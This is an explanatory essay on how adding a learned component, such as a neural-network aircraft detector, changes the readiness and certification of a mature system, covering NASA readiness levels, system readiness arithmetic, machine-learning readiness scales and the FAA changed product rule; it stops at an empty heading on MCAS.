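# How adding a learned component changes the readiness of a mature system

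## What readiness levels measure and what a learned component is

Technology readiness is the extent to which people have shown that a technology works, and under what conditions. Engineers rate it before they build the technology into a larger system. Regulators make a related but separate judgement before they let the public depend on that system. Both judgements get harder when someone extends a proven system with a component that learned its behaviour from data.

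A light aircraft belongs to a type with years of safe service. Its owner adds a camera and a computer that has learned from images to pick out other aircraft in the sky. The airframe, engine and old instruments are unchanged. Is the aircraft still as ready as it was?

Daedalean, a Swiss software company, and the avionics maker Avidyne developed a real detector much like this one, called PilotEye. Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an already certified design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was to validate it in parallel. *Behind the Scenes*, the developer's own account in Future Transport News, dates the application to December 2021. By June 2025 the two regulators had finished two of four audits, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots*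 (2025), and the company hoped for approval by the end of that year. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean staff, describes how a detector of this kind works. A camera takes 12-megapixel images. Ordinary software cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and a neural network draws a box around anything in a tile that looks like an aircraft and gives the box a category and a confidence value. Ordinary software then links the boxes from successive images into tracks and discards tracks that do not persist. It combines the remaining tracks with data from the aircraft's existing collision-avoidance equipment and sends them to the pilot's display.

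The detector supplements that equipment without replacing any of it, but it still interacts with unchanged parts. It uses the aircraft's height above the ground, which it gets from existing systems, to decide whether to suppress its output. It also shares a display with the older traffic warnings, so Cima and colleagues require different symbols for the two.

### The readiness scale

The usual measure of maturity is the technology readiness level, or TRL. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the scale in 1974 with seven levels. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and later extended the scale to nine. The US Department of Defense began using readiness assessments in the 1990s.

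At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 2 they have formulated an application, at level 3 they have a proof of concept, and at level 4 a component works in the laboratory. At level 8 the finished system has passed its qualification tests. Levels 5, 6, 7 and 9 matter most for a change to a working system. The middle columns below follow NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, and the last column applies them to the detector.

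| Level | What developers demonstrate | Environment | A plausible equivalent for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A component or medium-fidelity assembly with realistic supporting elements | Relevant, often simulated | Network and tracker process recorded flight video and feed a simulated cockpit |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype of the system or subsystem | Relevant | Flight-grade camera and computer on a test aircraft, with planned encounters |
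| 7 | A prototype with all key functions | Operational, on the actual platform | Prototype in the intended aircraft type, in ordinary traffic |
| 9 | The final product | Actual missions | Production units in service with ordinary pilots |

Assigning a readiness level depends a good deal on what "relevant environment" means. NASA's one-line definition of level 6 puts the prototype in an operational environment, the same wording as for level 7, but the hardware description beside it says a relevant environment. NASA (2023) cited unclear definitions as one of the issues behind the best-practice guide it published in 2020–21. For a heat shield, engineers can at least list the temperatures and pressures that make a test relevant. For a network that processes images of the sky, the list would have to include haze, sun angle and the colour of the fields behind a white glider, and nobody can be sure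 that it is complete.

NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines a TRL at its most basic as a description of performance history. Assessors determine the level by asking what has been demonstrated and under what conditions. A TRL therefore describes the past performance of a particular configuration. Adding the camera doesn't invalidate the aircraft's service record, but that record may no longer apply to the aircraft in its new configuration.

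### Readiness and certification

A readiness assessment is meant to inform a decision about money or a programme. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, ties assessments to the points at which a programme commits major resources. A technology normally moves from research into product development at technology readiness level (TRL) 6, and preferably at TRL 7. If a technology is below TRL 7 at the preliminary design review, GAO considers the design to lack a solid technical basis.

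According to GAO, a readiness assessment does not remove risk, assign a risk level, or predict whether a project will meet its cost, schedule or performance goals. It covers only "critical technologies", which are new or used in a new way and which the system needs to meet its performance requirements. GAO allows for assessments during a product's service life when the operator plans an upgrade. But an optional traffic detector might arguably never count as critical, because the aircraft can fly without it.

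A certificate, unlike a readiness level, is a legal finding by an authority that a design meets requirements set by regulation. The applicant has to show compliance with each requirement, whether or not anyone is making a budget decision.

A system can reach TRL 9 without a certificate, or hold a certificate before reaching TRL 9. A space probe that has completed its mission is at TRL 9 but has no type certificate. An airliner on the day of its first delivery has a certificate but is at TRL 8, because it has no record of operation. A modified system can also be certified before it has such a record. On the day the regulator approves adding the detector to the aircraft, the combination is legal to fly, but no one has yet flown it in ordinary service.

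### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The host system is the mature, usually certified system to which it is added. In the detector, only the neural network is learned. Although learned trackers exist, Cima and colleagues use conventional software for both image preparation and tracking because this makes the safety analysis easier.

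The network differs from the software around it in four respects, the first of which is how its requirements are specified. An engineer can specify that the detector must report aircraft of a given size at a given distance, but nobody can write down what an aircraft looks like in every light and from every angle. Mathematically, a function *f* assigns the correct set of boxes to each image *x*, but no one knows how to program *f*. Developers instead collect pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*), where *δ* is the small error that labelling introduces, and train the network to approximate *f* by fitting these pairs. The data are therefore part of the requirement, which is incomplete if they leave out relevant cases.

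Then there is the matter of tracing. In conventional avionics, reviewers follow each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, on why this fails: "there are no lines of code that can be checked" against requirements. There are millions of parameters, and no single one of them is responsible for gliders. (The network does run on ordinary code, and reviewers can trace that. It just contains little of what determines whether the detector sees the glider.)

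The detector's error rate also has to be estimated statistically, from a sample of tests. Its network is fixed after training and gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can repeat any result they have already seen. But they cannot tell from the parameters how the network will respond to an image that nobody has tried, so AOPA goes too far in concluding that the system is always predictable. If the detector finds the other aircraft in all of 3,000 independent test encounters, the usual 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about one in a thousand. The sample size has to be counted in encounters rather than images, because successive video frames of one glider are nowhere near independent.

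Even what counts as a detection is a matter of degree. Cima and colleagues give the example of an output that assigns 0.45 to "fixed-wing", 0.45 to "rotorcraft" and 0.1 to "no object". These scores indicate fairly high confidence that an object is present but don't favor either type. Whether the pilot should get a warning depends on what the rest of the system needs.

Any such estimate holds only for conditions like those of the sample, so a learned component comes with an operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Cima and colleagues propose that the detector's domain be daytime visual flight from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft banked no more than 60 degrees. The measured error rate is not evidence of how well the detector works outside that domain. It is also an average, so the detector may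 make errors more often in some conditions within the domain.

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA finds the customary descriptions of an aircraft's operating limits too coarse for a learned component. It asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed "operational design domain" for the learned part, which then determines what data developers collect. For example, "daytime" is specific enough for a flight manual but gives developers almost no guidance on which training images to collect. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes building the detailed domain from explicit parameters and categories of data, rather than from scenarios as developers of self-driving cars do. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*,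 Werner (2026) describes defining both domains and keeping a traceable link from them to the network as a key remaining challenge. Without that link, a good test score may not cover the conditions in which the aircraft is permitted to fly.

Finally, retraining can change the behaviour of the whole component. When a programmer corrects one routine, a reviewer can see that the other lines are unchanged. Training adjusts parameters throughout the network, so an update meant to improve the detection of drones can make it miss some gliders that the old version found. Test results apply only to the version tested, so EASA's paper covers only models that are frozen at approval, and Daedalean tests its updates before mechanics install them on the ground.

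Because of these properties, the existing approval process does not suit learned components. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether current aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, calls the older, requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. EASA's remedy is "learning assurance", which extends the usual development checks with planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model.

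### Levels of testing and assurance

Engineers test a system at several levels, and passing one does not imply passing the next. They first test the detector alone, using images that the developers kept out of training. They then test it on the flight computer, because developers often have to compress a network to make it run in real time, and the compressed version may produce different outputs. Integration tests connect the network to the tracker, the height input, the collision-avoidance equipment and the display. Whole-system tests fly the aircraft with a pilot. Operation then exposes the system to conditions that the tests did not cover.

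Error rates change between the network's output and what the pilot sees. The tracker removes many false alarms that last for a single image, and it can bridge a few images in which the network missed a target, so the pilot may get better information than expected from the network's score alone. But a correct warning may help less than expected from component tests if it appears on a crowded display, next to a second symbol for the same aircraft.

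Regulators demand more of this work when a failure could do more harm. Civil aviation grades the severity of a failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major or minor. It then assigns each part a development assurance level, from A for the most severe failures to E for those with no effect on safety. The level sets how rigorous the development and checking must be, and is not a measured failure rate.

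The same network can fall under different levels depending on its use. Cima and colleagues describe one use in which their detector advises a pilot, who can look out of the window, and another in which it feeds a fully autonomous flight control system. The images and operating conditions are the same for both, but in the second use no person can spot an aircraft that the detector misses.

EASA is starting with learned components at the lower levels of this scale. Its concept paper initially excludes levels A and B for networks trained on labelled examples, and it does not let designers argue for a reduced level inside the learned part, at least until there is more experience. According to AIN, the target for PilotEye is level C, the highest that EASA's paper would allow. EASA is still preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026.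 In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

### Four answers

Engineers and regulators have four broad answers to the question about the aircraft.

- Reassess the whole system, because a proven system in a changed configuration is no longer the one that earned the rating; NASA's guidance for reused systems takes this line.
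- Reassess what the change affects and keep the old findings for the rest, as the rules for changed aircraft designs allow.
- Contain the learned component, so that a simpler and verified part of the system can overrule it or take over before it does harm.
- Give up the readiness level as the basis for reliance, and use a structured safety argument together with evidence from operation.

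## The case for reassessing the whole system

If a TRL records what one configuration did under certain conditions, a modified configuration has no record, however good the original's was, so the whole system should be reassessed. NASA applies this argument to "heritage" systems, which are proven systems that a project adopts for a new use. It warns that adapting them often requires technological development, and that projects that overlook this tend to skimp on the necessary steps.

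### NASA's rules for reused systems

Under the heritage rule, a proven system drops to TRL 5, at least at first, if its architecture and environment have changed. If further analysis shows that the new environment or architecture is close enough to the old one, assessors can then settle on TRL 6 or 7. They cannot return the system straight to the top level, and NASA's most important point is that it "is no longer at TRL 9".

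The difference between TRL 5 and TRL 6 matters because it can decide whether a programme may proceed. *The TRA Tool* (Popovich, 2025), a conference talk by a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, quotes the US Defense Department's 2009 guidance. According to that guidance, US law required a major defence programme to demonstrate its technology in a relevant environment, which is TRL 6, before it could enter full development. A fielded system that drops to TRL 5 would no longer meet that requirement.

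NASA wrote the rule for an old system that moves to a new setting, whereas the light aircraft stays in its setting and receives a new part. The reasoning still applies to the aircraft's individual parts, because each part's environment includes the rest of the aircraft. With the detector aboard, the old collision-avoidance equipment feeds data to a tracker and shares its display with a second set of symbols, but its service history comes from aircraft where it did neither. A new component can therefore change the conditions in which unmodified parts operate. Many safety engineers go further and treat safety as a property of the whole system. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an international panel argued for a whole-aircraft view of design changes.

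NASA's rule, though, requires both the architecture and the environment to have changed. Read literally, it may not apply to the aircraft, which still flies in the same sky, but that reading is weak because haze and sun angle vary so much. A more generous reading gives a readiness level of 6 or 7.

Another rule gives a system the level of its least mature element, because a system that needs all its parts cannot work if one of them doesn't. If one element is at TRL 2, the system is at TRL 2, even if everything else has flown for decades. A second element at TRL 2 would not lower the system's level further. NASA covers this with a separate rating, the "advancement degree of difficulty", which estimates how hard it will be to bring each element up to the required level.

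NASA also gives an assembled unit a lower TRL until someone has integrated its elements, even if each element has a high TRL. Senior engineers judge together how much lower it should be, based on how complex the integration is.

NASA's guidance for people who propose space missions lists common major weaknesses that its reviewers find in readiness claims. One is that a team rates only its components and then assigns the same TRL to the whole system without explaining why the component ratings justify it. Having every component at TRL 6 is therefore not enough to put an instrument at TRL 6.

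A worked example from NASA is similar to the aircraft's case. A project reuses the pointing system of an earlier small satellite and adds a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft, because the new mission needs tighter control. The new mission also lasts longer, so the hardware will be exposed to more radiation. NASA tells proposers that the system's readiness level depends on its integration as well as on its least ready component. The magnetometer keeps its TRL 9, however, because the same off-the-shelf unit is accurate enough for the new mission and has flown for long enough on other missions, although the earlier mission lasted only 90 days.

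The magnetometer example shows that reassessing a whole system need not mean demoting every part of it. Assessors must check whether each part's record covers the new use, and sometimes it does. Similarly, the TRL guidelines of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2017) link readiness levels to categories of heritage and treat reuse as a transfer of maturity.

### Scoring the links between parts

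NASA's "how much lower" is a matter of judgement. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) tried to calculate it in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*. They argue that a TRL was never meant to describe integration. Their example is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Engineers had evaluated two technologies independently, one using metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

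Their remedy starts with a second scale, the integration readiness level (IRL), which rates each link between two technologies from 1 to 9.

| IRL | What engineers have established about the link |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have chosen a medium for it |
| 2 | The two technologies can influence each other through it |
| 3 | Both can interpret the data they exchange |
| 4 | A check confirms that the data received are the data sent |
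| 5 | At least one side can start, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | The data carry labels, including units, and each side can translate them for its own use |
| 7 | The link meets its requirements for performance, throughput and reliability |
| 8 | It has worked in a demonstration of the whole system |
| 9 | It has worked in actual missions |

The orbiter's fault would have shown up at level 6. A learned component can cause a subtler version of the same fault. Suppose a retrained detector still reports confidence as a number between 0 and 1, but the detections it scores at 0.6 are now correct less often than before. The label and format are still right, but a tracker with a threshold at 0.6 will behave differently. Engineers would have to reach level 7 or 8 to notice the change.

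The system readiness level (SRL) combines the two scales. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9 so that they run up to 1. Write *t*ⱼ for the readiness of part *j* and *r*ᵢⱼ for the readiness of the link between parts *i* and *j*, with 0 where there is no link and 1 for a part's link to itself. Each part then gets a score

*s*ᵢ = (1/*n*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ*t*ⱼ

where *n*ᵢ is the number of links that part *i* has, plus one for itself. The SRL of the system is the plain average of these scores.

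In a hypothetical system, a sensor, a tracker, a flight computer and a display are connected in a chain. All four parts are at TRL 9, all three links are at IRL 9, and the SRL is 1. A learned tracker at TRL 6 then replaces the original, and both its links start at IRL 5.

| Part | Calculation after the swap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | (1 + 5/9 × 6/9) ÷ 2 | 0.69 |
| Learned tracker | (5/9 + 6/9 + 5/9) ÷ 3 | 0.59 |
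| Flight computer | (5/9 × 6/9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 | 0.79 |
| Display | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 | 1.00 |
| Whole chain | average of the four | 0.77 |

The lowest-element rule gives the same chain a 6, and the heritage rule gives it a 5 at first. An SRL of 0.77 falls in the range from 0.60 to 0.79, which Sauser and colleagues match to system development and demonstration. The chain no longer counts as a finished system under any of the three methods, but they differ in how far they lower its readiness.

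The SRL does capture something that a list of TRLs omits. The sensor's score falls to 0.69 although the sensor itself hasn't changed. Sauser and colleagues found the same pattern in their illustration, a naval command system with 20 technologies and invented but plausible ratings. One technology had a TRL of 9 but a score of only 0.58, because both its links were at IRL 5. That put it a whole acquisition phase behind its system, which scored 0.76.

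The display, however, still scores a perfect 1, because the formula covers only direct links and the display has none to the tracker. But a false track would pass through a flight computer working exactly as specified and reach the pilot on the display. Anyone who used the scores to decide where to test would start with the tracker and its neighbours and skip the display.

The average causes a different problem, because adding mature parts raises the SRL without improving the existing ones. If another four mature parts are linked at IRL 9 to the far end of the chain, after the display, the SRL rises from 0.77 to 0.88, which Sauser and colleagues match to production. A chain of *n* parts extended in this way has an SRL of about 1 − 0.93/*n*, so with ten parts it reaches 0.91 and qualifies for "operations and support". An airliner with thousands of listed parts could take on a barely tested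 learned component with almost no drop in its SRL.

Sauser and colleagues partly answer this by limiting the average to critical technologies, which they weight equally for that reason. But the score then depends on which technologies someone counts as critical, and in an old aircraft with one new part there is no obvious cutoff.

### Whether the arithmetic means anything

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objects to how the SRL is calculated from TRLs and IRLs. These levels are ordinal, so they give an order without measuring the distance between levels, just as places in a race don't give the gap in seconds between runners. Kujawski calls multiplying and averaging such numbers "meaningless", and the result can mislead a programme because it looks like a measurement. Several major defence programmes had already adopted the SRL by then, without adequate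 scrutiny in Kujawski's view.

This could affect the choice between two learned trackers for the same four-part chain. Tracker A is at TRL 6 with links at IRL 5, and tracker B is at TRL 5 with links at IRL 6. The formula gives 0.767 for the chain with A and 0.776 with B, so B looks better. But the Defense Department's definitions describe TRL 6 as "a major step up" from TRL 5. An assessor who takes that seriously might count TRL 5 as 4 and space the lower levels more closely to fit below it. The chain with B would then score 0.752, and A would look better, even though the levels are in the same order and neither tracker has changed.

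Sauser and colleagues had anticipated the objection four years earlier. They compared the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also gives numbers to ordinal grades but which people still find useful. They wrote that an SRL should be compared only with earlier or later values for the same system, for the same reason that a 3.2 in physics is hard to compare with a 3.8 in biology. They advised managers to look at the spread of scores across the parts as well as the single figure. They had tried several formulas and chose this one because it was the simplest and responded most robustly to a change in any one level.

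This reply deals with the padded chain reasonably well. If the list of parts stays fixed from one assessment to the next, nobody can raise the score by lengthening it. I don't think the reply deals with the two trackers, since both chains are versions of the same system, and choosing between versions is one of the uses that Sauser and colleagues propose for the SRL. The separate scores don't help either, because they come from the same multiplication. That leaves the SRL as a warning. If a part's score drops while its own TRL stays the same, the part has an immature neighbour or an immature link. But engineers can see that from a table of TRLs and IRLs without multiplying anything.

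The SRL is still in use. In 2025, Popovich described a modelling tool that calculates a design's lowest and average TRL, the score of each part and the overall SRL. Popovich thinks that using either the lowest or the average TRL oversimplifies, but also doubts whether one number can describe an interface that spans several kinds of engineering. Popovich also notes that the SRL's written definitions "don't always match the math".

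A later version of the SRL has nine levels, each with a description. Simply multiplying the padded chain's 0.88 by 9 puts it at about level 8, which is described as engineers having demonstrated the system's interoperability in an operational environment. In the example, they have got only as far as starting and stopping the tracker's connections.

The IRL definitions have also changed. In the 2009 table, level 5 required control of a connection. The version Popovich uses requires far more at that level, since engineers must validate the linked functions in a relevant environment, but both would enter the same formula as a 5.

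There is also little evidence that the SRL predicts anything. Sauser and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which concluded that the IRL would have exposed the weak integrations in the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, but the analysts already knew what had gone wrong. Sauser and colleagues called for trials on real programmes, and in 2025 Popovich still listed as future work a study of past programmes to learn what a normal SRL looks like.

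Kujawski concedes that the valid qualitative alternatives have limited usefulness too. For upgrades of heritage systems, among others, Kujawski advises assessing the technical, cost and schedule risks quantitatively. The case for reassessing the whole system therefore doesn't depend on the SRL, and is probably stronger without it.

### Scales for learned components

NASA's rules cover occasional changes, such as moving an old instrument to a new spacecraft, but developers may change a learned component every few weeks. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale with this in mind. Its Machine Learning TRL runs from 0 to 9. At level 4, a team shows that its model works on real data from the intended use. By level 5, the model has become a module of a larger application. The team brings the code up to product quality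 at level 6 and integrates it with existing production systems at level 7. At level 8, the team demonstrates the system in its final form under expected conditions, and at level 9 it deploys the system and monitors it continuously.

Each level ends with a review, and the panel grows as the stakes rise. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research group. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents all the product's stakeholders and checks each requirement against its evidence. A "TRL Card" accompanies the model and lists its data, assumptions, known weaknesses and intended use. The framework keeps NASA's lowest-element rule, so one immature model or data pipeline sets the level of the whole system.

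The main departure is the "switchback", a deliberate return to a lower level. The journal version, *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes switchbacks prompted by circumstances, such as a team finding that it needs more research, from those the process prescribes in advance. One prescribed switchback amounts to a heritage rule for learned systems, because any change to a component of the deployed version, however small, sends it back to level 7 or earlier. The paper's reason is that even an improvement can have unintended consequences, such as delays or bias.

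At level 7 the team has to repeat its integration tests. It runs each new version on a fixed "golden dataset", to compare versions, and on the scenarios that matter most for safety or cost. It also runs metamorphic tests, which check whether outputs relate to each other as they should when nobody knows the right answer for each one. For example, if an image is mirrored, the aircraft detector should produce mirrored boxes.

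Most machine learning projects begin at around level 4 with an existing model, and Lavin and colleagues warn against returning to a level the team never went through. For example, an avionics firm that bought its network from a supplier can repeat integration tests, but it may not have the people or data to reopen the research.

The paper's case histories are some of the best support for the whole-system view. Lavin and colleagues describe a system that looks for defects in manufactured metal surfaces. When the developers moved it to another site, the images differed enough to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so they had to add recalibration to their release process. Another model examines brain tissue. According to its TRL Card, the images in use are assumed to come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, and a new imaging source requires retraining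 the full model. In both cases, a change that an engineer might call minor made the old test results unreliable for the new setting.

A third case involves SHERPA, a mature simulator used by physicists at CERN, which has about a million lines of code and took two decades to develop. A team wanted a machine learning method to steer it, so that they could work backwards from observed particles to the events that produced them. Rewriting SHERPA was not an option, so the team intercepted its random number draws and let the new software control them. A reviewer who checked only for altered lines in SHERPA's code would have found nothing to reassess, even though the source of its random numbers had changed.

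These are developers' accounts of their own projects, and none compares similar projects with and without the framework. They show that the problems are real, but it is still unknown whether Machine Learning TRL prevents them better than ordinary good testing.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adds the question of whether people have good reason to rely on a system, which no test of the equipment can establish. A group drawn from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, developed the levels for spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. One axis rates the autonomy's readiness from 1 to 9. The other rates trust, starting with a designer who finds the performance acceptable and understandable. A tester has to agree at level 3 and an operator in a simulation at level 5. Level 9 requires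 acceptance by the whole community of operators, including in conditions known to cause errors. Comparing the two ratings shows whether people are overconfident in a system that isn't ready or are leaving a good one switched off.

Their example is a neural network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another. At level 7, a real spacecraft in orbit practises docking with a target simulated on a computer on the ground, so it cannot hit anything. At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in stages, and before each stage the network computes its manoeuvre and waits for permission. Level 9 requires successful missions in several programmes, which is stricter than NASA's top level.

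This second axis is quite important for a modified host. Pilots may have trusted the old traffic display for years, and they can extend that trust to the new symbols on the same screen before anyone has tested whether it is justified. Reassessing only the equipment would miss this.

The levels are not yet consistent or complete. At level 6 the software has to meet all flight-code standards, but level 7 describes it again as "early prototypes", in the same words as level 3. There is also no rule for changes to a system that has already reached level 9. Hobbs and colleagues present the levels as a supplement to TRLs and a starting point for discussion, and ask to hear from anyone who applies them.

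### Who uses these scales

No programme appears to have published an account of using the Space Trusted Autonomy levels. The Space Force helped write them but still uses the ordinary technology readiness levels (TRLs) in at least one prominent programme. According to Halldale's *Space Force Program Helps Mature Tech*, the service's innovation arm began a "TRL Bootcamp" with the Aerospace Corporation in early 2024. Companies spend two to six months there with technical experts and test equipment, and the assessors use NASA's levels. AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, says the results help programme managers judge whether commercial technology is ready to advance.

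Adapted scales are more common in medical research, where reviewers use them to sort published studies. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review, rates each study on TRLs adapted to machine learning. A model tested only on old clinical records gets a 4, and one evaluated on newly collected patient data under a stated protocol gets a 6. If a study reports too little to decide between two levels, the reviewers assign the lower. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* also rates studies, but it starts from NASA's original scale and adds six ratings of its own, including whether anyone has tested the model at another site. A "TRL 5" in one review therefore need not match a "TRL 5" in the other. Both reviews also use their ratings to summarise a field, not to decide whether to put a particular model into a particular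 hospital system.

*RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying AI readiness automatically, lists Machine Learning TRL as one of several competing adaptations and describes a general move from one scale to many, with separate ratings for data, governance and human factors. Formal standards are less developed. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) reports that space agencies have no finalised standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project defines its own. The handbook offers interim guidance for European space software, but excludes the most critical category.

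### What a reset costs

If regulators or customers insisted on the strict version, and every replacement of a learned component returned the host system to readiness level 5, the expense would depend on how much work the reset required. NASA's procedure takes less work than it might seem, because assessors apply the rule to the system first and then work down through its parts to find which ones need development. A new camera doesn't require testing the wings again, but someone does have to explain why the old evidence about the wings still holds. For a small camera, that explanation may take only a paragraph.

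Reassessing the learned component itself takes much more work. A developer releasing an update of the aircraft detector every three months, and testing each one afresh on 3,000 independent encounters, would need about 33 encounters a day. Replaying recorded encounters from a golden dataset takes far less work. But if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same recordings, they gradually stop being an independent test.

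A reset doesn't ground the aircraft, because the old version can stay in service while the new one regains its readiness level. That helps less when the update is a repair. If the detector turns out to miss gliders in haze, the faulty version has its service record and a TRL of 9, while the corrected version has a TRL of 5 and needs months of work. An operator who relied on the TRL alone would keep flying with the fault. Lavin and colleagues call NASA's full process "overkill" for machine learning, and their return to level 7 is a smaller reset, but it also applies to repairs as much as to new features.

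Resetting the score after every change also makes it less informative. An aircraft with a new traffic display and one controlled by a neural network would both start again at 5, although the second change is far more dangerous. People also respond to thresholds. Popovich observes that anything at TRL 6 or above generally avoids scrutiny, that sales material tends to inflate the levels, and that teams can tailor the "relevant environment" to suit their claim. If a reset is expensive enough, a manufacturer has good reason to present a new component as a minor revision of the old one.

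NASA allows a readiness level of 6 or 7 to keep the rule from becoming absurd, but most of the practical difficulty is in deciding whether the new setting is "sufficiently close" to the old. For a reaction wheel, assessors can compare radiation doses and pointing requirements. But the defect detector moved between two sites that did the same job, and only the change in its error rates showed that they weren't close enough.

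## The case for reassessing only what the change affects

NASA's heritage rule first lowers the rating of a changed system, then lets assessors restore what they can. Aviation law instead keeps the old approval in place, and the applicant reopens only the parts that the change affects. In the United States, this is the changed product rule, sections 21.19 and 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations. The rule governs certificates rather than TRLs, but it also determines how much of the old evidence still counts.

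### How the changed product rule works

Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to put a different engine in an approved aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the standards of the day. This was not a great burden, the FAA wrote in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), because the standards changed little between applications. Once the standards began to change quickly, the regulator required a new certificate only for extensive changes. Over the decades, manufacturers made long series of modest changes, so the latest model could differ greatly from the original and still be held to many of the original's standards. The FAA wrote the present rule in 2000 to apply newer standards to such aircraft without treating every change as a new design.

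The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the agency's guidance on the rule, divides the work into eight steps. The applicant starts by naming the exact configuration it wants to change and describing the change. It must also count earlier changes of the same kind made since the standards for that area were last updated, so a 5% weight increase that follows increases of 4% and 3% counts as about 12%.

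At step 2 the applicant and the FAA check whether the change is substantial. Under section 21.19, a change is substantial if it is so extensive that it requires "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The section appears as *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. In practice, a substantial change means most of the old evidence no longer applies, even as the basis of an argument from similarity.

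If the change is not substantial, the applicant can accept the latest standards at step 3 and skip the next two steps. Otherwise it sorts its changes into related groups. A longer fuselage, a higher maximum weight and more thrust form one group if they all serve to carry more passengers, while a new avionics suite fitted at the same time is a separate group. At step 5 the FAA decides whether each group is significant. Under section 21.101 (eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*), a change is automatically significant if the product does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. Pressurising a previously unpressurised cabin is an example.

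The applicant then lists the affected areas and the standards that apply to each. At step 7, the applicant can ask to be excused from the latest version of a standard if complying would add little safety or be impractical. Finally, the FAA checks that the resulting set of standards is adequate. If none of them covers a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

| Class of change | Which standards apply | What the applicant must show again |
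|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Usually those the product already met | The change and the affected area |
| Significant | The latest, with exceptions | The change and the affected area |
| Substantial | The latest, under a new type certificate | The entire product |

Only a substantial change reopens the whole certification. Classifying a change as "significant" mainly determines which edition of the standards applies, rather than how much work the applicant has to repeat.

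The amount of repeated work depends on the affected area, which for the FAA includes anything that needs a new finding of compliance, even if nobody has touched it. For example, adding a fuel tank changes how fuel moves around the aircraft and how the gauges measure it, so the existing tanks are part of the affected area too. An applicant has to justify leaving anything out of that area.

The light aircraft with the traffic detector would probably be treated less strictly than an airliner. For aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds or less, section 21.101 lets the applicant use the standards in the original type certificate, unless the FAA finds the change significant in some area. Those standards could be decades old and would contain nothing about learned components. The FAA would then have to rely on special conditions, which must provide the same level of safety as the current standards.

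### Why regulators spare the rest

In 2000, the FAA gave two reasons for not applying new standards to areas unaffected by a change. One was cost, and the other was that redesigning a part that works can introduce unforeseen problems, which could make the aircraft less safe. The agency saw little sense in changing well-understood designs with a good service record just to meet a newer standard, unless regulators had written that standard to fix a fault in those designs.

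The wording of the 2000 rule didn't fully match this intention. It required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied, which could mean the whole product, and the FAA amended the rule in December 2012. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) states that the purpose is to have applicants evaluate the change and its effect on the product, not to recertify the entire product.

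Another argument is that owners will go without a modest improvement to an old aircraft if it brings a large compliance bill. According to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), if one new standard were enough to make a change significant, the applicant would have to meet the latest version of every standard for the affected area, and safety upgrades to older products could become too expensive. The committee, which advises the FAA and includes industry members, argues this from first principles and not from a count of abandoned upgrades. The argument is plausible for the traffic detector, though, because an owner who had to bring a 1970s airframe up to current standards to fit a collision-warning camera would almost certainly fly without one.

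These arguments are mostly about redesign. They show why an old wing shouldn't have to meet a new standard for wings, but they have much less bearing on whether someone should check how the old wing behaves after the change. A regulator could require a broad check and still leave the old standards in place. The 737 MAX accidents drew attention to this checking.

### MCAS and the 2019 review

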